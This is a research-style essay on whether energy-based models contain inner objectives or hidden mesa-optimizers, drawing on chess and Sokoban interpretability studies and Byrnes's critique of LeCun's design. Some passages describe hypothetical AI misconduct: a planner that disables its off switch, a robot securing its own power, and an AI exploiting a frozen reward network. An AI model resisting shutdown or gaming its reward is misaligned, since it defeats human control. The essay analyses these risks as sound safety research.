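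Outside small energies like CRAM's, the known guarantees either cover only the search or depend on assumptions about the learned function. The Energy Transformer's energy must level off if the steps are small enough, and MesaNet's solver converges to the best linear fit, but the resulting prediction can still be wrong in both cases. Huang, Block and colleagues' result covers the quality of the answer, but only on average, and it assumes that the reward model is accurate enough on the language model's usual responses. No comparable guarantee is known for a trained EBT or EBR.

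Where an exact checker exists, it can replace such a guarantee. A short program can reject a Sudoku board that breaks the rules, and a proof checker can reject a faulty proof, so a false minimum wastes time but does not produce a wrong answer. Gladstone and colleagues designed EBTs for text and video prediction, where no such checker exists.

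## Whether a built-in optimizer makes an emergent one less likely

Building a search into a model may make training less likely to produce a second, hidden one. Hubinger and colleagues suggested this in 2019 in a short passage on what they call hard-coded optimization. If the architecture supplies the search and training supplies only the objective, the model gains less from learning its own search. Their example was Monte Carlo tree search, which chess and Go programs use to explore possible sequences of moves, but the argument also covers descent on a learned energy.

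When Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues posted the passage on the Alignment Forum, a reader asked how hard-coding a search would help, since the danger comes from a wrong inner objective. They answered that it might keep mesa-optimizers from arising. This claim is narrow, because hard-coding does not correct the objective of the built-in search.

### What the argument assumes

Hubinger and colleagues use a toy model to explain why training might produce a search at all. They measure optimization in bits, where each bit halves the set of remaining options. Training has $P$ bits to spend on $N$ kinds of situation, each of which needs its own policy. Producing a model that can search by $x$ bits in any situation costs $f(x)$ of them, and training spreads the rest evenly. Each situation then gets

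$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

A learned search helps more when the environment is more varied. Suppose $P$ is 1,000 and $f(x) = x^2$. With 2 kinds of situation, the best $x$ is 1. With 20 kinds, the best $x$ is 10, and each situation gets 55 bits, compared with 50 without a learned search.

The toy model does not include a built-in search, and the conclusion depends on how one adds it. If the built-in search contributes 8 bits on top of everything else, every option improves by 8 and the best $x$ is still 10. The built-in search makes a learned one less useful only if the two overlap. Suppose they overlap completely, so only the stronger one counts. With 8 built-in bits, a model without a learned search gets 58 bits and a model with one still gets 55, so learning to search lowers the total. With 3 built-in bits, the totals are 53 and 55, so learning to search raises it.

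The argument therefore applies only if the built-in search does the same job as the one training would otherwise produce, and does it well enough that learning another search would help too little to be worthwhile. The loss must also score the model's answer after the built-in search has run, because otherwise the search can't reduce the loss. Unrolled training meets this requirement. IRED and CRAM never run their searches in training, so the argument doesn't directly apply to them, although their training tasks may be simple enough not to require a search.

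The argument also gets support from the way training changes weights gradually. Hubinger and colleagues note that an optimization algorithm may bring no benefit until much of it is in place. A partly formed search would probably help even less in a model that already searches well. The mesa-layer gives some indirect support too, since it did well against deeper transformers that had to learn their own fitting procedure.

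### Where a second search could form

An energy network can itself be deep enough to contain a search. CRAM's maze energy is too simple for that, but a large Energy-Based Transformer (EBT) is not. Such a network could learn the linear energy $-y^*y/\alpha$, and the refinement step would then only copy out an answer $y^*$ that the network had already found, possibly by searching.

How much the network gains from an internal search depends on whether scoring a candidate is easier than finding one. In Sudoku, scoring is easier because it only requires counting broken rules. In chess, the quality of a move depends on the replies to it, so the network would have to look ahead to score moves accurately, even if a separate procedure chose among them.

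Unrolled training also shapes the path of the search. Designers fix the form of each update, but training determines what the early steps compute for the later ones, particularly in an EBR, whose internal state can hold intermediate results. Hubinger and colleagues list such memory among the features that make mesa-optimizers more likely, because it gives a learned algorithm more time to finish its computation. A built-in optimizer that repeatedly updates a large state therefore supplies some of what an emergent optimizer needs. However, energy descent restricts the possible procedures, because every update must follow the gradient of one function.

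A weak built-in search leaves more of the computation to the network. Most EBTs trained with very short searches, so each gradient had to supply a large part of the total change to the prediction. EBRs trained with much longer searches and a smaller network. If the argument is right, a hidden search is more likely in a large EBT than in an EBR, but the published work on these models doesn't include a test for one.

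### Look-ahead in a chess network

In the 2019 forum discussion, Hubinger and colleagues suspected that AlphaZero's neural network already did some searching of its own, in addition to the program's tree search. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, tested this idea on Leela Chess Zero, a similar chess engine, with its tree search switched off. Leela's network has 15 layers and 109 million parameters, and it reaches a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess even when it picks each move in a single pass.

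Jenner and colleagues selected 22,500 puzzles that this network solves and a smaller version does not. They altered each board slightly so that the winning move no longer worked as well. They then copied the activations for one square from the network's run on the altered board into its run on the original, to measure how much its choice of move depended on information stored at that square.

The destination square of the third move, which is the player's next move after the opponent's reply, had an unusually large effect. Replacing its activations in layer 10 reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Excluding the first move's destination and the altered square, the most important of the other squares gave a reduction of 0.55.

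One attention head often carries information from the third move's destination back to the first move's. Zeroing that one connection, out of about 1.5 million attention weights in the network, reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. Jenner and colleagues also trained a probe that identified the third move's destination with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on a network with random weights.

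These results show that the network uses information about a future move, but Jenner and colleagues did not test whether it compares several lines of play. They also chose puzzles that require look-ahead. In 83% of these, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in the rest.

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extends the analysis and finds information in the network about positions up to seven moves ahead. It also reports evidence that the network considers more than one sequence of moves, though this varies greatly between positions. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats Jenner and colleagues' tests on puzzles whose solutions the network "forgets". It attributes the failures to learned priors that override look-ahead, so a network can contain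 a look-ahead mechanism that doesn't determine its final move.

Leela's network learned to look ahead even though the engine has a strong built-in search, which shows that a search elsewhere in a system need not prevent an emergent one. However, the network was trained to predict in one pass, without the help of a search, what an earlier model's tree searches had found. Leela is therefore much weaker evidence against the hard-coding argument as it applies to models whose loss scores the answer after the search.

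### Planning in Sokoban agents

Sokoban is a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable. In 2019, Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced DRC, a recurrent network that plays it well. The version that most later work studies applies three layers three times before each action and keeps its internal state between actions. The network learns from rewards alone, and its architecture has no world model or search procedure.

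Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained linear probes on a network's activations for each square of the board to predict whether a box will leave that square, and in which direction. Together, these predictions form connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grow forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and the network replaces a route that turns out to be blocked. During training, these plans appeared at about the same time as the network's ability to benefit from extra computation.

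In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) found that letting the network run for six extra steps before its first move raised its success rate by 4.7%, while more than 16 steps brought a slight decline. A probe predicted box movements up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. When the researchers edited the activations to change a box's planned direction, the agent followed the edit 49% of the time on average. It followed at least one of the three alternative directions 82.5% of the time.

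The agent also sometimes walks in a circle early in a level, although every step reduces its reward. Its plan improves faster during these circles than at other times, and giving it six extra steps of computation at the start eliminated about 75% of the early circles. The agent apparently learned during training to get more computation by delaying its first push.

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) traced the mechanism to the network's weights. In the internal state, 59 channels store the planned direction at each square. Erasing the memory of these channels lowered the solve rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37. Some weights extend a route one square at a time, and negative values at obstacles spread back along a blocked route and erase it. Multiplying the extension weights by 1.4 let the network solve a 40×40 level, although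 it had trained only on 10×10 boards.

It is less clear whether this is a mesa-optimizer in Hubinger and colleagues' sense, because their definition requires an explicit objective. The 2024 study found no representation of how good each plan was and concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not generate several plans and choose the best. The 2025 study found that stronger route segments suppress conflicting weaker ones. That is a form of selection, but it is not obvious that a segment's strength measures the plan's value.

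The Sokoban results support the argument's starting point that training can produce planning when the architecture provides only repeated computation and memory. They don't show whether a built-in planner would have made this learned planning unnecessary.

### What researchers can inspect in each kind

| | Built-in energy descent | Emergent planning in Leela and DRC |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | The energy network's output, which anyone with the model can compute for any candidate | Not located; the studies found future moves and plans |
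| Progress | The energy after each step | Visible only after researchers find the right probes or channels |
| Number of steps | Set by the designers | Limited by depth in Leela; DRC can continue planning across actions |

Each advantage of a built-in optimizer has limits. Except in small energies such as CRAM's, knowing where the energy is computed does not explain which answers get low energy, and a falling energy does not guarantee a better answer. A cap on refinement steps does limit a built-in optimizer's computation, but a similar cap can fail for an emergent planner. DRC had a fixed amount of computation per action, and the agent got more by walking in circles.

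Byrnes (2020), in *Mesa-Optimizers vs “Steered Optimizers”*, describes a related problem in systems whose designers write the planning algorithm but let it learn its goals from rewards. Such a system starts out simple and becomes harder to understand as it builds a model of the world. By default, its designers do not know what its goals are at any given time, even though they wrote the algorithm that pursues them. An energy-based model with fixed weights avoids part of this problem because its energy function does not change during use, so developers can examine the same function they will deploy.

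None of these advantages extends to a second search inside the energy network. That search could use a different objective, its progress would not appear in the energy readings, and a cap on refinement steps would still let it use the network's full depth at every step.

### A direct test

Hubinger and colleagues gave theoretical reasons but ran no experiment. The chess and Sokoban studies did not include a matching model with search built into its forward pass. The EBR experiment that replaced energy descent with a learned update did compare matched models, but it measured accuracy and did not examine what the networks computed internally.

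A direct test could train two kinds of network with the same layers on the same solved Sokoban levels. One would apply a learned update to a candidate plan, and the other would use its layers to compute the plan's energy, then revise the plan by descending that energy. The second kind would be trained in separate versions with 1, 3, 10 and 30 refinement steps, so that the built-in search ranged from weak to strong.

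Researchers would then look for planning within a single pass through each network. A probe could mislead them because a partly refined candidate already contains much of the solution. They would have to give every network a random candidate, so that any information about later moves came from the network's own computation, then edit that information and check whether the next update changed accordingly.

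If the hard-coding argument is right, models with more built-in steps should show weaker planning within a single pass, even when they solve equally many levels. If planning stays equally strong, the built-in search is adding to an emergent one rather than replacing it. Repeating the test with deeper energy networks, which have more capacity to learn their own search, would show whether any reduction persists.

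## Whether a learned energy is an inner objective

Hubinger and colleagues define a mesa-optimizer as a system that arises from training and searches among options using an objective explicitly represented inside it. Its inner objective is whatever criterion worked in training, rather than one the programmers specified. An energy-based model fits only part of this definition, because training produces the energy that the search minimizes, but designers write the search itself.

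"Risks from Learned Optimization" (Hubinger et al., 2019) mentions two systems that are partly designed and partly learned. TreeQN runs a tree search inside its network, and Universal Planning Networks choose actions by gradient descent inside theirs. The paper calls TreeQN an optimizer by design and notes that the descent in Universal Planning Networks is built in. It uses both to illustrate what training might someday produce by itself, not as examples of mesa-optimizers.

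### The definition applied to three systems

| | Energy-Based Transformer | CRAM | Latent planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Options it searches | Predictions, such as probabilities for the next token | Filled-in boards | Sequences of actions |
| Explicit objective | The output of a large network | A sum of costs for pairs of cells | The distance between a predicted state and the goal |
| Supplied by training | The whole energy | The costs | The encoder and the predictor |
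| Supplied by people | The descent rule | The search, the starting board and the form of the energy | The search, the distance formula and the goal |

All three systems search, and a program can print the number that each search minimizes. None fully meets the last requirement, because people wrote all three searches.

The systems differ in how much of the objective people wrote. An Energy-Based Transformer (EBT) learns its whole energy in training. In a planner such as DINO-WM, the designers chose the distance formula and the user supplies the goal image, so training determines only what the distance measures. That can still matter. With the encoder that ignores a block's angle, a wrongly turned block counts as a success, although nobody chose that.

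### Reasons to call the energy an inner objective

An EBT's training loss depends on the actual next token, which is unknown when the model is in use, so the refinement steps follow only the learned energy. Hubinger and colleagues similarly describe mesa-optimizers as systems whose output, after training, depends on the inner objective and no longer on the base objective. If the two objectives disagree on an unfamiliar input, the output follows the inner one.

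Such a disagreement occurred in Liu and colleagues' maze experiments with the robot planners, where long searches kept optimizing the learned cost after it had stopped matching the task.

Hubinger and colleagues also distinguish the danger that a system optimizes when nobody intended it to from the danger that it optimizes for the wrong thing. Designers who build in a search intend the optimization, but the learned energy can still be the wrong objective. An EBT contains nothing like an agent, but that doesn't rule it out as a mesa-optimizer. Hubinger and colleagues use the term for any network that runs an optimization process, not for a smaller agent inside the network.

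### Reasons not to

The most literal objection is that an EBT's developers wrote its search, whereas a mesa-optimizer in the original sense arises because searching helped with the training task. This is partly a dispute about words, but it matters in practice because developers may not know that their model contains a mesa-optimizer that arose in training.

A more serious objection is that the energy may be only a means of producing good updates. Unrolled training scores the final candidate, not how the energy ranks other answers. The linear energy $-6y$ from the earlier example gives the right answer, 3, only because the search stops after one step. That energy keeps falling as $y$ increases past 3, so finding the lowest energy would not predict the model's answer.

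One way to test for this is to run a more thorough search on the same energy. If low energy explains the model's answers, the search should return the same ones. Energies like the one CRAM learns for Sudoku should pass, since Hoover and colleagues cite earlier methods that learn such energies from solved puzzles and hand them to an exact solver. CRAM's maze energy fails because it is lower for an empty board than for the correct path. Hoover and colleagues point out that this is why an exact solver such as toulbar2 can't find the path.

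Whether Energy-Based Reasoners (EBRs) settle at correct answers depends on the task. On Sudoku, the norm of their energy gradient usually falls below the stopping threshold of 0.2 at correct boards. But when Hoover and colleagues trained EBRs on mazes with a single path, the norm stayed near 2 even at correct answers. The search therefore found the path without settling at a minimum, and it had to stop after a fixed number of updates. On these mazes, the energy seems to work at least partly as a source of useful updates.

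The last objection is that most energies rank predictions, not states of the world. This does not exclude them from the definition, which counts possible outputs among the options a system can search. But Hubinger and colleagues are most concerned about optimizers whose objectives and search procedures generalize to the real world. An EBT's refinement steps change only the candidate prediction. A video-prediction model can lower its energy by changing the frame it predicts, but not by rearranging the scene. People may act on its predictions, but the search does not take that into account.

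### Selection and control

In *Selection vs Control* (2019), the AI safety researcher Abram Demski argues that the word "optimizer" covers two kinds of process. A selection process tries out options, gets feedback on each and returns a good one, and only the final choice matters. A control process gets a single attempt, in which every choice affects what is possible next. His example of control is a heat-seeking missile, which may steer by fixed formulas without comparing any options.

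Hubinger and colleagues' definition covers only selection. Demski doubts that this is the right boundary, because a control process can be powerful without an explicit objective. Plants, for example, achieve complicated results in complicated environments, even though no part of a plant seems to represent a target.

A chess program does both selection and control, in Demski's terms. It chooses each move by comparing many possibilities, but it gets only one chance to play the game. Similarly, a latent planner compares thousands of imagined plans and then takes an action it can't undo. Demski compares the distinction to that between a map and the territory. The search can do only as well as its model allows, while the result depends on the real environment.

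*Search-in-Territory vs Search-in-Map* (2021) illustrates the added risk with a pile of rocks. Someone who compares the rocks directly on a balance has to trust only the balance. Someone who records each rock's weight in a spreadsheet and searches the spreadsheet also has to trust the records and find the right rock again. A latent planner is like the spreadsheet search, because its choice depends on the accuracy of its encoder, predictor and distance formula.

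An EBT is closer to pure selection, since only its final prediction counts. Demski also treats a search that makes small changes to its current option as selection. But an EBT compares few options. Choosing the best of five candidates provides at most $\log_2 5$, or 2.3, bits of optimization, while singling out one token from a vocabulary of 50,277 takes 15.6 bits. The rest has to come from the gradients. Demski observes that when evaluating each option takes more resources, a search has to rely less on trial and error and more on making each choice well, which makes it more like control. An EBT that takes two or three steps is near the control end of this range, while CRAM, whose search can make over half a million single-cell moves on one Sudoku, is near the selection end.

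An energy is then an inner objective to the degree that the answer comes from comparing options by their energy. Demski tentatively suggests that selection and control may be two kinds of analysis rather than two kinds of system. Both kinds of analysis can be useful for the same EBT. A researcher can treat the EBT as an ordinary function of its input to predict its answer after the usual three steps, but has to know where its energy is low to predict what happens after 300.

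### Two energies with the same training loss

An energy can fit all the training data and still represent the wrong goal. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an agent trained in mazes where every door is red and nothing else is. Their example can be written as a family of energies. Let $d$ be 1 if a plan ends at a door and 0 otherwise, and let $r$ be 1 if it ends at something red:

$$E_w = w(1 - d) + (1 - w)(1 - r)$$

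With $w = 1$, the energy is low only at doors, and with $w = 0$, it is low only at red things. In the training mazes, $d$ and $r$ are always equal, so the energy is $1 - d$ for every value of $w$. Contrastive and unrolled training therefore each give the same loss for every $w$.

In a maze with a blue door and a red crate, the door has energy $1 - w$ and the crate has energy $w$, so the agent goes to the crate if $w$ is below 0.5. More refinement steps or restarts will only make it reach the crate more reliably.

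More training mazes of the same kind wouldn't determine $w$, but one maze with a blue door would. Without such a maze, $w$ depends on which solutions the training method favors. A penalty on $w^2 + (1-w)^2$, for instance, leads to $w = 0.5$, where the blue door and the red crate tie. A network that learns to recognize colors more easily than doors might end up with a lower $w$.

Hubinger and colleagues call a mesa-optimizer pseudo-aligned if its objective agrees with the base objective on the training data but not reliably elsewhere. This differs from getting stuck at a spurious minimum. In their door example, the agent still understands the maze and finds an efficient route, but to the wrong object. The example is a thought experiment, so it shows that training can leave the objective undetermined but doesn't show how often this happens.

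### What dead-end pruning does and does not prove

The closest observed example is CRAM's maze energy, which prunes dead ends instead of finding paths. It solved every test maze with a single path but none with loops.

This shows that a perfect test score does not reveal which rule a model has learned, and that an objective can be hard to identify even in a model with 18 parameters. Hubinger and colleagues use the term behavioral objective for what a system's behavior appears to optimize. On the test mazes, CRAM's behavioral objective is finding paths, but its energy is lowest for an empty board. Neither objective describes what CRAM does, which also depends on starting with every open cell switched on.

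The result does not prove that training produced a wrong objective when it could have produced the right one. Costs for neighboring cells can't measure the distance to the goal, so no setting of the 18 numbers would find shortest paths in general. Hoover and colleagues do not say whether they retrained these costs on Maze-Hard, but retraining could not have removed this limit. In the door example, by contrast, the network could have represented either goal.

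Pruning was still visible even after Hoover and colleagues added a layer that computes distances. That version failed on only one test maze, the same one in all three training runs. In that maze, a six-cell dead end beside the correct path stayed on because its cells kept each other on through the pair costs.

### When the energy scores the consequences of actions

An energy over puzzle boards that generalizes badly produces a wrong board, but an energy over action sequences can lead a robot to act harmfully. The search for low-energy sequences may also favor actions that don't appear in any term of the energy.

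Suppose a robot is 10 meters from its goal, and the energy of a plan is the robot's expected final distance from the goal. There is a 20% chance that someone will switch the robot off before it sets out, so going straight to the goal has an energy of 2. Disabling the switch first takes time and leaves the robot half a meter short, for an energy of 0.5. The search therefore selects the plan that disables the switch, even though the energy has no term for the switch.

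AI safety researchers call this instrumental convergence. A system can reach almost any goal more easily if it keeps running, gains resources and prevents others from changing its goals. The robot example is hypothetical, and it requires a world model that predicts what people will do and how that affects the plan. The planners tested on mazes and robot arms plan over short horizons and were trained on recordings for which modeling people would be of little use.

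### Steered optimizers

In 2020, Byrnes argued that an inner alignment problem can arise even if training never produces a search. In his example, a "steered optimizer," people write the planner, and the system learns what tends to bring rewards and adopts those things as goals.

Byrnes argues that writing the goal into the program, which might seem safer, may be impossible if the system learns all its concepts from experience. A programmer who wants it to make paperclips can't refer to its concept of a paperclip, because that concept doesn't exist until the system has run for a while.

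Byrnes thinks the human brain works roughly like this. Someone who tries a new food and enjoys it acquires the goal of eating it again. But people can also interfere with the process, for example by avoiding a drug they expect to be addictive because taking it would create a goal they don't want. A machine might similarly avoid situations in which rewards would change its goals.

One reader suggested that a misaligned system of this kind might try to escape its steering too early and so reveal itself. Byrnes thought this was possible but would not rely on it. He based his case on argument and the comparison with the brain, and in 2020 he could not name an existing system of this type.

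An EBT's energy stays fixed while it is in use, so an EBT is not a steered optimizer. LeCun's proposed architecture, which has a fixed intrinsic cost and a learned critic, is much closer to one.

### Byrnes's critique of LeCun's cost module

LeCun writes in his 2022 paper that the intrinsic cost must stay fixed to prevent the agent from drifting toward bad behavior. He lists possible terms for this cost, including pain, hunger and curiosity, along with social drives such as enjoying people's company and finding their pain unpleasant. He presents the design as a way to build AI that people can control.

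*LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023), also by Byrnes, argues that some of these terms would make an AI harder to control. If a robot's cost rises as its battery runs down, and it predicts that people might not recharge it, it has a reason to secure its own power supply. Removing hunger, pain and curiosity from the list would not solve the problem, because curiosity may be necessary for learning, and useful goals such as designing a better solar cell can have the same side effect.

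The social terms raise a different problem, because LeCun's paper doesn't explain how to compute them. Byrnes sketches one method. People rate video frames by whether the humans in them are happy, in pain or praising the robot. A network learns to predict the ratings, and the designers freeze its weights and make its score part of the intrinsic cost. But a scene of people kept on drugs and constantly thanking the robot might get excellent ratings. The network would also make mistakes on unfamiliar images, and a planner could find images that exploit them. Byrnes imagines an AI that edits films until the network scores some odd texture as extreme happiness.

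The critic can also be wrong. It has to estimate the future cost of plans unlike those it was trained on, and a search through many plans will tend to find ones whose cost it underestimates.

Small-scale experiments on latent planners support this last point. However, replanning from new camera images can correct such errors, and a critic can also learn from the intrinsic cost that follows, unless the mistake has caused irreversible harm.

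Errors in the frozen network are harder to correct because new observations seem to confirm them. The odd film produces a low cost every time, so making it seems to have been a good idea. An encoder that ignores a block's angle has the same fault, because the distance computed from the next image is also zero, even when the block's angle is wrong.

The exploited errors in these experiments made robots fail at their tasks. None of the robots competently pursued a different goal or sought power. Byrnes's predictions of such behavior are supported only by argument, and they assume a far more capable planner and errors that add up to a coherent goal.

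One reader objected that LeCun's cost module receives the world model's internal state instead of raw images. Byrnes replied that this might reduce the network's mistakes, but that people would find internal states harder to label than video. He also asked how a fixed module could work if the world model keeps learning. Freezing the module keeps the objective fixed only if the representation also stays fixed. For example, the cost might depend on the third number in the state, which at first encodes whether a person is in pain. After more training, that number may encode something else, and the unchanged formula would then measure the wrong thing.

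Other replies suggested ways to repair the design, without testing them in experiments. *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* (2023) suggests architectural changes that might answer Byrnes's objections. A commenter on his post proposed training separate networks to translate the world model's states into text, and updating the world model slowly enough for people and safety checks to keep up.

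LeCun does not appear to have answered Byrnes directly. He has written on Twitter that he expects alignment to be manageable and easier than many people claim, and that the debate is speculation until someone has a design for human-level AI. In a *Scientific American* article he co-wrote, he argued that intelligence does not by itself create a drive to dominate.

Byrnes doesn't assume such a drive, since the robot in his example seeks control only to keep its battery charged. LeCun's point about speculation is harder to dismiss, because how serious these errors are depends on details that his paper leaves open. Byrnes answers that if researchers solve everything else first, they may learn how to build a capable agent before they know which cost would make it safe.

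### Whether people can audit an explicit energy

People can compute an explicit energy for any candidate, including answers the model would never give. This provides more information than watching the model's behavior, which shows only the candidate it selects. In the door example, measuring the energy of a blue door is enough to answer the question, because that energy is $1 - w$.

An explicit energy makes each test more informative, but the auditor still has to think of which tests to run, such as one with a blue door. Hubinger and colleagues describe inner alignment partly as a problem of testing a system enough to establish its objective, and they suggest borrowing methods that choose new test environments based on earlier results.

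The energy value also gives little information by itself. An EBT's energies are not comparable between inputs. For a single input, they show which candidate the model ranks higher, but not why. A low energy for a red door could be due to its color or to its being a door. The energy may depend on hundreds of millions of weights, and researchers trying to state its goal in words face the same difficulties as with any other network of that size.

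A readable energy can reveal how a model works when test results don't. CRAM was pruning dead ends, which was not apparent from a thousand test mazes but could be worked out from its 18 costs and the starting board. Hoover and colleagues could read these costs because they had restricted the energy to costs between neighboring cells, but this restriction also kept CRAM from solving mazes with loops.

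Explicit energies may also help with formal verification, proving that a system has some property in every case. Hubinger and colleagues note that verifying mesa-optimizers is difficult partly because nobody has a formal definition of optimization. Researchers can avoid that problem for a known energy by stating a property of the energy itself, such as that every Sudoku board with a repeated digit in a row, column or box has an energy above the stopping threshold. CRAM's costs are simple enough for researchers to prove this. But nobody knows how to write down the property to prove for an energy that is supposed to measure human welfare.

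Byrnes sees a more modest advantage in systems with separate parts. Even if the world model and the critic are both unreadable, developers know where each is stored, what it does and how it learns, so they can intervene on either one separately. A reader replied that such labels can mislead, because planning may also develop inside the critic, and values inside the world model. Byrnes considers a hidden planner in the world model unlikely and manageable in systems of this kind, but he offers no test. The chess engine Leela partly supports the reader's concern, because its network learned to look ahead even though the engine already had a separate search program.
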